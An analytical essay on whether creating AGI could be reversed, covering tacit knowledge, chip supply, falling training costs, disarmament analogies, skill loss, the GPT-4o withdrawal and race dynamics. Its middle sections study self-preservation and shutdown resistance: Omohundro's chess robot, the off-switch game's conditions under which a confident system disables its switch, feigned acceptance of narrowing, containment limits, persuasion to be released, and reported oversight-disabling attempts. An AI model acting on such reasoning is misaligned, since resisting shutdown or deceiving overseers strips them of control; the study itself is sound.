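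If no copy survived, people would have to train a new system, and much of the method is public. O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models appeared in the last section, are not a leading AI company, but they trained several language models from scratch. Code is also a more complete record than the documents at a weapons plant, because a copied program is identical to the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a weapons expert who said that the paperwork had never been exact enough to guarantee identical bombs, because materials varied between batches and workers filled the gaps with their own habits.

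Still, some of the skill is surely tacit. Engineers have to choose the training data, judge from small experiments what will work on a large scale, decide whether a sudden rise in errors will correct itself, and keep thousands of chips working together for months. The leading companies also keep many of their methods secret, but unlike tacit knowledge, secrets can be written down, and they will then survive in a company's files after everyone who knew them has left.

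The short lag of open-weight models is a rough indication that none of this is a big obstacle at present. Their developers produce results similar to the leading companies' within months, without the companies' code or internal notes. The Soviet Union, with a detailed diagram of the American atomic bomb, took four years to build its own. But the comparison is seriously flawed, because the open-weight developers are experienced teams in an active field. They hire people from one another, read the same papers and can study the outputs of the models they are trying to match. Their success shows how fast know-how spreads among practitioners, but it is not evidence that someone with only the documents could do the same after fifty years in which nobody had trained a large model.

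Lost skill would probably come back faster in AI than in weapons design, however. Weapons designers learned from a limited number of expensive tests, and they could work out only roughly what had happened in each one, because the explosion destroyed any instruments near it and instruments inside the bomb would have stopped it from working. An engineer who trains a neural network can record every number in it at every step and can practise on a small model for very little money, so a new generation could learn from thousands of mistakes in a year.

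Surviving AI models could also supply what people had forgotten. A model trained on papers, manuals and code can explain how to train a model and write much of the software, whereas a stored nuclear warhead can help someone learn to build another only if they take it apart. By definition, an AGI could do nearly all the work of an AI engineer. Weaker models would also be useful, and many are already on private disks. MacKenzie and Spinardi regarded tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human expertise into machines. It is less of a barrier for systems that learn by trial and error, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did on its programming tasks, because they can acquire skills that nobody has put into words.

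So the nuclear argument applies to AI only if every copy of every AGI disappears, along with the weaker models that could help rebuild one, and the people who know how to train such systems then stop for long enough that nobody with experience is left. A catastrophe that destroyed most of the world's computers could lead to this, but it is hard to imagine a policy that would. Know-how alone therefore strongly supports premise 3.

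### Chips, factories and power

Know-how is not enough to build an AGI, which helps anyone who wants a reversal. The same is true of nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a state needs for them besides the will to have them, including various kinds of expert, enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, computing power, money and a test site. Several of these are large and hard to hide. Building the American plutonium reactors employed 45,000 people at its peak.

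Advanced chips play a similar part in AI. A few factories, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all of the best ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, dominates the supply of machines that print the finest circuits. Chipmaking also depends heavily on the experience of the people who run those machines. If the factories closed for two generations, MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument would probably apply better to chipmaking than to AI software.

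A large training run is visible because it needs so many chips and so much power. For example, a run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is within Aguirre's range for the leading models of early 2025, would take about 1.45 million chip-days if each chip managed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. That is roughly 14,500 chips running for 100 days. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would use about 10 megawatts, as much as several thousand homes. An inspector could look for the project's suppliers, building and electricity contract.

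Restrictions on chips would work against stored copies too, since a model that nobody can run has no effect. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. No government would close the factories that supply chips for its phones, cars and hospitals just to prevent AGI, so a workable restriction would have to target only large concentrations of the most powerful chips. Existing chips would remain a problem for some years, until they failed or their owners handed them over.

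### The falling cost of rebuilding

The amount of computing that a given capability requires does not stay the same. As an illustration, suppose that a system costs $100 million to train and that the cost of matching it falls threefold each year. Then

cost after n years = $100 million ÷ 3<sup>n</sup>

The cost is $33 million after one year, $3.7 million after three years, and about $0.4 million after five years. By then, a small company or a rich individual could afford a project that once required a large company.

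The threefold rate is close to a published estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. At that rate, the $100 million system would cost about $0.55 million after five years. The estimate is quite uncertain, and a plausible range of 5 to 14 months per halving puts the final cost between about $24,000 and $5 million. Cheaper chips, which the estimate leaves out, would lower the cost further.

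These savings would gradually defeat any restriction that relies on the size of a training run. At the central estimate, the run that needed 14,500 chips would need about 80 after five years, and 80 chips fit in a few cabinets in an ordinary office building. Nuclear weapons have been easier to control in this respect because the amount of plutonium in a bomb has not shrunk at a comparable rate. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped that intelligence agencies would detect an attempt to reinvent the bomb before it succeeded, which was reasonable because producing the nuclear material would probably still take a big industrial plant.

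However, costs fall only while people keep doing research and building better chips. If a reversal ended that work, the cost of rebuilding would stop falling, and might rise as engineers retired and equipment wore out. The five-year sum therefore applies to a world in which one AGI is gone but the field carries on. This would happen if a company deleted its system and its competitors kept working. It might also happen under a treaty that banned general systems and encouraged narrow ones, since the two use much the same chips and many of the same methods. Progress on narrow systems such as scan readers and translators would then make AGI cheaper to build every year, even if no one was working on it.

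### Making abandonment hard to reverse

Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, asks how a country that gave up nuclear weapons could make it difficult to go back to them. Diplomats have wanted nuclear disarmament to be "irreversible" since at least 2000, when parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted this as a principle, but they have rarely explained what they mean by the word.

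Ritchie argues that no process can guarantee irreversible disarmament, because a country determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, will probably succeed. He therefore treats irreversibility as a matter of degree and adapts a scale that researchers at the organisation VERTIC proposed in 2011. The scale runs from taking warheads apart but keeping the components to giving up every means of producing warheads. Ritchie would extend it to restrictions on civilian nuclear power and even to a change in how much a society values military strength. He also distinguishes the capacity to rearm, meaning materials, expertise and infrastructure, from the intent to do so.

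The theory behind this comes from research on large technical systems, such as electricity grids. A weapons programme lasts only as long as people keep connecting its materials, skills, institutions, and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. If the connections break but the parts survive, the decline is "weak", and people can reassemble the system fairly easily. The decline becomes "strong" when the parts themselves disappear, for instance when experts die or factories close.

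Weak decline can turn into strong decline without anyone intending it. Ritchie's example is the American weapons programme in the 1990s. The government meant to keep a large arsenal, but after the Cold War senior officials lost interest, ambitious officers avoided nuclear careers, and safety problems closed important plants. When the Rocky Flats plant shut, officials estimated that replacing its capabilities elsewhere would take at least 12 years. Stopping the decline took deliberate effort and a lot of money. Ritchie concludes that a disarmed country could not easily keep a weapons programme on standby for decades, since the will to pay for it would fade along with the skills.

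The same scale applies to AI, but its low end is much lower. If companies stopped using an AGI but stored the weights, they could reverse the decision in the time it takes to load a file. If they erased the weights but kept the data, code, chips and staff, rebuilding the AGI would take one training run, perhaps a few months. If they had also dispersed the teams, destroyed the code and broken up the data centres, rebuilding it would take years. At the high end, governments would restrict the production of advanced chips for any purpose, which would be the counterpart of giving up nuclear power and about as unpopular.

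*Nuclear Weapons Production Complexes in a Disarmed World* (2023) makes a related point about infrastructure, which it says carries "the seeds for re-armament". Its remedy is to identify the facilities that are essential for making weapons and decide what to do with each. For AI, the obvious candidates are the chip factories and the largest data centres. A data centre is much easier to convert than a weapons plant, however, and just as easy to convert back. The same building could run weather forecasts one week and train a general model the next. The old image of beating swords into ploughshares has the same weakness, since a smith can reheat a ploughshare. (Isaiah, the prophet who used it, appears at the start of Ford's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* (2024), which is sceptical of the whole idea.)

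Ritchie also stresses that giving up a technology requires building new institutions as well as removing old ones. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped pay for civilian research by former weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. It also bought uranium from dismantled Russian warheads after Russia had diluted it into reactor fuel. An AI equivalent might fund engineers to work on narrow systems and buy up large stocks of chips. But work on narrow AI would keep those engineers practised in the skills that an AGI project needs, just as nuclear power maintains skills that a weapons programme needs.

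Beliefs might last longer than any of these measures. Ritchie observes that countries such as Britain would now find it extremely hard to make slavery or chemical warfare respectable again, although nothing physical prevents them. If people came to see training an AGI the same way, few engineers would want to do it and many would report a colleague who tried. The framework shows that such a change in beliefs could gain strength over time, though governments might never agree to start it.

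A stigma of this kind deters most people, but reversing AGI would require deterring nearly everyone. A country that secretly kept ten warheads would need a factory to make more, whereas someone who kept an AGI on one hard drive could make as many copies as there were chips to run them. Inspectors could not hope to find the drive, so any lasting reversal would depend on controlling the chips.

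## Whether the system itself would prevent a reversal

According to the first half of premise 4, a system would act to stop its owner from erasing it, though owners who plan an erasure usually assume it would not. This is the part of the argument that could make the change strictly irreversible. The usual case for it is that a system pursuing almost any goal will do worse if people switch it off or restrict it. This is a claim about planning, and it does not assume that machines fear death or dislike people.

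### Why most goals seem to favour staying on

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and their goals unless designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible. An unplugged robot wins no games, so any plan that keeps it running scores better by its own measure. Nothing in the goal counts against violence, so the best plan might include attacking a roboticist who tries to unplug it. The robot would also have reason to keep copies of itself in different places, and to resist an engineer who wanted it to play checkers too, since it would then play less chess.

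In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, such as survival, better technology and more resources, because these help with so many final goals. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. The argument for survival applies only if the agent's goal extends into the future and the agent can help achieve it by still being there.

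Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping its goals is in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals continues to exist. Such a system might let its owner delete one copy while others were running, but resist an attempt to retrain them all.

The argument is weaker for narrowing. An agent would normally have reason to keep its general learning capacity, because greater intelligence usually helps it reach its goals. But Bostrom notes that intelligence has drawbacks, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little of its own. He mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Similarly, a system that had already learned everything its goal required might lose little if its owner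 made it narrow.

### What a system would need in order to resist

The argument needs three premises about the system:

1. It has stable goals that extend into the future.
2. It understands its situation, including that people can stop it and may intend to.
3. It has the means to prevent them.

An ordinary chess program plans many moves ahead, but its model of the world contains only the board, so it cannot plan around a power switch. A general system trained on human writing would know about data centres, backups and the people who run them. Aguirre reports that models have tried to disable oversight, but these attempts do not show that a model could stop a determined owner from shutting it down.

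Whether a system has the means to prevent a reversal depends largely on its surroundings. If it runs in one data centre with no outside connection, it can do little except influence the staff. But its owners may misjudge what it can do, as OpenAI did with the research model that reached the internet.

The method of reversal also affects the system's motive to resist. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI unsure of winning a conflict with humanity has less reason to start one, and that its choice depends on how much it expects to gain from cooperating. Suppose a system values complete success at 100 and failure at 0. If its owners want to narrow it but would leave it doing work it values at 60, it gains by resisting only if its chance of success is above 60%. If they want to delete it and nothing else will pursue its goal, complying is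 worth 0, so it gains by resisting even if its chance of success is 1%.

Omohundro similarly thinks a system might accept a change to its goals if the alternative were worse, much as a criminal might agree to rehabilitation to avoid prison. A weak AGI might therefore accept narrowing to avoid deletion. It might also pretend to accept and wait for a better chance to resist, so its cooperation would not be good evidence that it no longer wanted to.

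### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether a system with goals could still have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their robot tries to do what a particular person wants but is unsure what that is. It can switch itself off, act at once without giving her a chance to intervene, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. She knows what the action is worth to her, but she cannot write her preferences directly into the robot.

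Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its options are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a person who judges perfectly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by deferring to the human, because she stops the action whenever it would do harm. It leaves the off switch alone because her decision gives it information about its own goal, so it does not need to value obedience. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whether the action was good or bad, the robot would learn nothing from being switched off and would have no reason to allow it.

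Real people make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of deferring for any pattern of human error. If the person in the example makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

At e = 0.4 this equals 2, the same as acting at once, so the robot gains nothing by deferring. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better by her own standards if it ignores her.

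More generally, when the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot estimates that the action is more likely good than bad, it has reason to defer only if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate at which the reason to defer is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
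| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The last row shows a system that is certain of its goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that such a system gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect judge, and expects to lose by deferring to anyone who ever makes a mistake. Since no person is a perfect judge, the system has an incentive to disable its switch. Omohundro's chess robot is an example, because it is certain that chess is what matters.

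A system is sometimes right to ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But an overconfident system could wrongly treat competent adults the same way.

The game applies to reversal if the proposed action is for the system to keep running. A system that seriously doubted whether people were better off with it would let them decide, so having goals does not by itself make a system resist. But this doubt may not last, because an AGI that had studied people for years would be more certain of what they wanted. If it came to judge their interests better than they did, it would have no reason within the game to defer to them, and they might be unable to remove it even though it meant them well.

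Designers could try to keep the system more uncertain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. A company selling the system would therefore have a reason to make it more confident.

### When uncertainty is not enough

Researchers have since found more ways for deference to fail. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI might not value learning, and that even if it did, it might not learn people's actual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their robot can learn about its goal only from the person at the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, study those sources, and then decide for itself.

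The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when it is helping a perfectly rational person. Suppose a system has tested a software update and knows it is safe, but its owner cannot see the results and sensibly rejects all updates she cannot check. The system serves her better by installing the update without asking. Letting the two exchange more information never lowers the best result they can achieve together, but limited communication can make the AI defer less often. These results are troubling because an AGI would presumably know many things its owners did not.

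Wängberg and colleagues list three other ways to make a system accept shutdown: making it indifferent to shutdown, preventing it from learning that shutdown is possible, and making it prefer to be off. The second seems hopeless for a system that can learn nearly anything, and the third would produce one that switched itself off as soon as it could. Indifference is more promising, but Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* describes a flaw that Soares and colleagues identified in 2015. An indifferent system has no reason to make even a tiny sacrifice to keep its off switch working, so it might build other programs that cannot be switched off.

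*The shutdown problem* (2024) is about designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The paper proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press, even to their own disadvantage. It presents the theorems as a guide to finding a solution, since a designer can look for a condition to give up. The theorems therefore support the view that agents are likely to resist shutdown by default, but not that resistance is unavoidable.

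### Goals drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the claim that almost any goal favours self-preservation. Gallow imagines a perfectly rational superintelligence with random desires, chosen without favouring any outcome, and calculates which choices it is likely to make. Gallow finds that, given any two options, it is equally likely to prefer either one. Gallow adds that an aim can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one because they would have to give up too much and would probably fail.

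Gallow finds that agents with random desires tend to favour options that leave less to chance, options that preserve their desires, and options that give them more choices later. None of these is a bias towards survival as such. In one example, the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. The agent is more likely to play at first than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to further choices.

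However, the bias towards more choices does favour survival in a simple shutdown decision. Suppose that shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among nine others. If the agent's desires are random, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it prefers shutdown only one time in ten. It can decide to stay on without first choosing among the other nine.

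This calculation assumes that resistance would certainly succeed. In more realistic decisions, resistance might fail and people's responses would be hard to predict, so Gallow's caution is fair there. But Gallow accepts that an agent inclined to preserve its desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change them. The paper is therefore a better objection to its main target, the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, than to the claim that a system would resist reversal.

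Random desires are also an odd model of a trained system. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow agreed that this was the right assumption to challenge, but asked critics which other distribution they would use. Training offers some guidance, because developers reward systems for completing tasks. This could make self-preservation more likely than it would be under random desires, since, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But developers can also reward a system for stopping when asked, and a modest task gives it little reason to do anything drastic. In Gallow's example, a system that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by gathering resources.

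Two other papers question the reasoning itself. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* claims that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support the argument. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, but this does not apply to a goal it has already abandoned.

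The timing argument may be right about what counts as irrational, but it offers owners little reassurance. A program that ranks plans by how many chess games they lead to will rank giving up chess near the bottom, whether or not that choice would be irrational. To predict whether the program will resist, an engineer needs to know how it chooses between plans.

### General ability without goals

A more basic objection is that a general system might not have goals at all. Gallow asks why a machine could not play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of them, as most existing technology does its work without wanting anything. A system that answered each question and then stopped would have no stake in whether it was still running tomorrow, so Bostrom's argument for survival would not apply to it. (Deutsch would probably deny that such a system was an AGI, because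 he thinks every AGI would be a person.)

MIRI expects superintelligent AI to behave as though it had goals, and thinks those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones. The argument depends only on how the system behaves, whatever it feels. For example, a system running a year-long building project has to find another way to finish when a supplier fails or a permit is late. If it treats shutdown as one more obstacle, it may look for a way round that too.

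This reply is convincing for systems that carry out long projects, but much less convincing for systems that only answer questions. The same model can do both. A short program can prompt a model for the next step in a project, carry out that step, report the result back to the model, and repeat until the project is finished. Whether a general system pursues goals may therefore depend on how people use it as well as on what it has learned. An owner can use it only to answer questions, but can't control how other people use their copies.

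### Whether containment is mathematically impossible

Some writers argue from mathematics that nobody could reliably control a very advanced AI. The best-known proof is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). It concerns a checker, a program that would examine any other program and its input and always correctly determine whether running it would harm people. The proof shows that no such checker can exist:

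1. Suppose that somebody has written the checker.
2. Take any harmless program, and build a new one that first runs it and then, if it ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if the original finishes, so the checker's answer reveals whether the original will ever finish.
4. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

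Alfonseca and colleagues' proof that containment is incomputable is correct, but it does not show that a particular system cannot be switched off. They define containment as blocking a program when it would do harm and allowing it otherwise, which requires predicting what the program will do. An off switch stops the program either way, without anyone having to predict what it would do. Anyone with access to the power supply can stop the computer, even though no program can determine for every other program whether it will stop.

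Like Majumdar's theorem about recognising an AGI, this one does not rule out a proof about a single system. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible for their size before they stop. Size is measured in states, and when their paper came out, nobody had proved which five-state program wrote the most. An online collaboration settled the question in 2024. People can sometimes settle one size with enough work, even though no single method can settle every size.

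The theorem does rule out a universal safety test. By similar reasoning, there is no universal test of whether an AI would accept shutdown. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate tests with a small error rate may be possible, and that people use smartphones every day without proof that they are safe. They doubt that a superintelligence would be safe enough in this practical sense, but computability theory cannot settle that question.

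Haider calls the containment problem "fundamentally unsolvable", but defines complete control as being able to fully predict an AI's actions and ensure that it is safe in every possible scenario, which is more control than any parent has over a toddler. Haider still recommends imperfect containment, with monitoring and human oversight. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) survey impossibility theorems in *Impossibility Results in AI*. They list "uncontainability" as proven but "uninterruptibility", the claim closest to the one at issue here, as an open question. They conclude that such deductive results rule out only guarantees of 100% security.

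Persuasion is a more practical threat to an off switch than undecidability. Alfonseca and colleagues mention an experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a text conversation and tried to talk another person into releasing it. He succeeded more than once, although the other players had been sure they would refuse. A system that could similarly persuade its operators not to use the switch would not need to disable it.

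## Whether people would still choose to reverse it

Creating a system that never resisted shutdown would still be practically irreversible if nobody was willing to shut it down (the second half of premise 4). People might refuse because they can no longer do the system's work themselves, because rivals would overtake them, or because they discover the harm only after they have come to depend on the system.

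### Skills that people stop using

Reliance on AI can erode a skill in two ways. People who have the skill get out of practice, and newcomers never acquire it.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the best-known field evidence about lost practice, which comes from colonoscopy. After several clinics introduced AI that helps spot suspicious growths, experienced doctors working without it found growths that can become cancer in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. But the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, only 19 doctors took part, and the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly. An earlier randomised trial had also found that this kind of AI did not improve detection, which makes it less likely that doctors had come to depend on it. The result is a reason to watch for lost skill, but it is a poor estimate of how fast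 skill is lost.

Experiments can control who gets AI, though they usually cover much simpler tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes one in which 168 people answered reading questions, about half of them with AI. After losing the AI, this half solved 76% of the last three problems, compared with 89% for people who had never had it. They also skipped more problems, so they may have lost persistence more than skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found no difference in accuracy on logic puzzles after the AI was gone, but people who had been able to use it cheaply took 112 seconds on average, compared with 92 for those who had no AI.

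*Brainrot* (2026) summarises a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice programmers, in which those using AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially when they used it passively. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) similarly finds that skill loss depends on how people use AI, and that an assistant can be designed to leave more of the thinking to the user. So far, such designs have prevented skill loss but have not made people more skilled than they would have been without AI.

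*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, recommends giving doctors back the practice that AI displaced. This is a simple remedy in principle for a doctor who is out of practice, but it cannot help someone who never had the skill. A new radiologist needs roughly ten years of training, including medical school, and experienced radiologists as teachers. The hospitals in the earlier example could therefore reverse their decision fairly easily after two years, but after thirty they might have no one left who could teach new radiologists.

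Human skills may start to decline before AI can do the work that requires them. Kulveit, Douglas et al. (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies and students have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect machines to take it over. If students expect AI to replace radiologists, fewer will choose radiology, and the resulting shortage will give hospitals another reason to buy AI that reads scans.

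### Learning about the harm too late

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of fossil fuels, whose effect on the climate became clear only when whole economies ran on them.

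AI has a version of this problem in which good results hide the harm. In the logic-puzzle study, people who used AI did worse afterwards than their results with it had suggested, while those who did not use it did slightly better than before. A hospital that looked only at the accuracy of its reports would see good figures, and might not learn how much its staff had forgotten until the AI failed. It could find out earlier by having doctors read some scans without AI each month, much as airlines have pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

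### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI has twice withdrawn a general model from people who relied on it. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the app without notice. Sam Altman promised the next day to bring it back for subscribers, and all paying users had it again by August 12 (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*).

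The second withdrawal lasted. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and it did. The company said that newer models now had the warmth and creativity people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the demand, since only paying users could choose the model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says programmers would still have access through the API, which lets other software use OpenAI's models. Wu reports that OpenAI removed one version from the API on February 17 but kept a version from November 2024.

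The protests were about both work and affection. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found attachment in 78.4% of Japanese posts and 38.2% of English posts from the first 48 hours.

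A vocal group got OpenAI to reverse its withdrawal of a model in a day, but could not do so six months later, when the company had given notice and most people had moved to something they liked at least as well. This suggests that unwillingness to give up a model can fade within months. However, these users moved from one general model to another and were not asked to manage without one, so the episode is evidence about withdrawing a product and only weak evidence about restoring a world in which people do the work.

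### Why neither of two states would give up AGI alone

People who would be happy without AGI might still keep it because a rival has it. Suppose two rival states, A and B, both have AGI, and each must decide whether to give it up. The table shows the two states' payoffs for each outcome, with A's first.

| | B gives it up | B keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| A gives it up | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A keeps it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

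If B gives AGI up, A gets 4 by keeping it and 3 by giving it up. If B keeps it, A gets 1 by keeping it and 0 by giving it up. A therefore does better by keeping AGI whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both keep it and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both gave it up. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to give AGI up does not solve it, because each state gains by breaking its promise.

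*Keep the Future Human* describes the same problem in the race to build AGI. Whenever somebody in America proposes stopping, others reply that China will rush ahead, and people in China can say the same about America. Aguirre thinks such a race can end in only four ways: the racers agree to stop or somebody forces them to, one wins and stops the others, they destroy each other's ability to continue, or they all reach superintelligence at about the same time.

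Inspections and penalties can change the result. Suppose that inspectors catch a state that secretly keeps AGI with probability p, and that being caught costs it F. Keeping AGI is then worth 4 − pF if the other state has given it up, and 1 − pF if it has not. Giving it up is better in both cases as long as

pF > 1

The inspectors need a better than even chance of catching a cheat if the penalty is 2, but a chance just above 20% is enough if the penalty is 5.

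Inspections can work even without a formal penalty if the honest state can restart its own system. If the payoffs are yearly amounts over ten years, two honest states get 30 each. A state that cheats for k years before the other finds out and restarts its AGI gets 4k + (10 − k) = 10 + 3k, which is more than 30 only if the cheating stays hidden for at least seven years. Stored weights make cheating easy, but they also make the threat to restart credible. The threat won't deter cheating, however, if a state that alone has AGI could use its lead to disarm the other permanently.

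The payoffs also depend on what leaders believe. If they came to doubt that even a sole owner could control AGI, the value of keeping it alone might fall from 4 to 2. Each state would then prefer to give AGI up if it expected the other to (3 against 2), but would still keep it if it expected the other to keep it (1 against 0). To give it up together, they would need reliable information about each other, but no penalties for keeping it.

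### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument about competition to the whole of society, arguing that economies and governments mostly serve people because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI did this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that kept people in these roles would lose out to those that did not. People would still vote and choose what to buy, but they would have less power to make companies and governments do what they want.

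A government that gets its money from oil rather than from taxing its citizens has less need to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. The usual remedies, such as state support for everyone who had lost their job, could make this worse, because people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They conclude that the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible", even if each AI system did what its owner asked.

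If this is right, people could lose the ability to reverse the change while still wanting to. People who wanted their old jobs and institutions back would have to win them from companies and officials who no longer needed their labour, taxes or consent.

Jedlička objects that this account leaves out conflict. People notice what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in America, Europe and China. That could make reversal easier, because a country that kept training its own radiologists could later help others train theirs.

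The objection is a good argument against the idea that people would slide into dependence without noticing, but a weaker reason to expect that they would succeed in reversing the change. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička also expects workers and companies that depend on AI to form a powerful bloc in its defence. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could help a government predict and suppress protest. Conflict makes the outcome less certain, which weakens the case for calling the change irreversible but does not show that reversal is likely.

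### Substrate needs convergence

The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who has written explanations of Landry's work, argue that AGI would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, whatever goals its designers gave it. In a 2023 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 181*), Landry says that narrow AI has real benefits, but that market forces and exaggerated hopes will push developers to make it general.

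Landry and Ellen define AGI as learning machinery that can maintain itself and make its own replacement parts without people. Their argument then has four steps:

1. The parts of such machinery change over time, as the system learns and builds new hardware.
2. Parts whose side effects help to produce more parts like them become more common, much as in natural selection.
3. Machines and people need different conditions. For example, making chips involves melting silicon at over 1,400 °C, while human bodies need water, oxygen and mild temperatures.
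4. No control system can detect and correct more than a small share of the side effects, so the environment drifts towards what the machines need.

They call this "substrate needs convergence", where the substrate is the material a system is made of. Landry estimates it would destroy the world's ecosystems in less than 500 years.

Critics doubt that the drift is inevitable. Selection needs variation, and computers can copy information so accurately that almost none need arise. Machines could also find better conditions elsewhere in the solar system. The most important objection is that a highly capable AI that cared about people would notice the drift and work against it. Ellen replies that the system would be part of a world far more complicated than any model it could hold, so it would miss some of the effects that matter. That may be true, but it could miss some effects without missing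 enough to kill everyone, just as people can control the temperature of a house without tracking every molecule of air.

The argument therefore describes a pressure that designers should take seriously, but does not prove that it would overcome every attempt to correct it. Landry and Ellen's definition also limits the argument to machinery that no longer needs people. As long as people run the mines, factories and power stations, they can refuse to supply the parts.

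### Useful technologies that people gave up

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is some evidence that people can give up a useful technology. CFCs were cheap, non-flammable chemicals that cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. Industry had used them for more than forty years when chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. This was a fairly clear case of Collingridge's dilemma, yet governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut production, and later agreed to end it almost completely.

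Several things made the phase-out of CFCs possible. A few large companies made most of the CFCs and could develop substitutes, so people did not have to give up refrigerators. Members of the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which reduced the gain from continuing alone, and a fund helped poorer countries switch to substitutes. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

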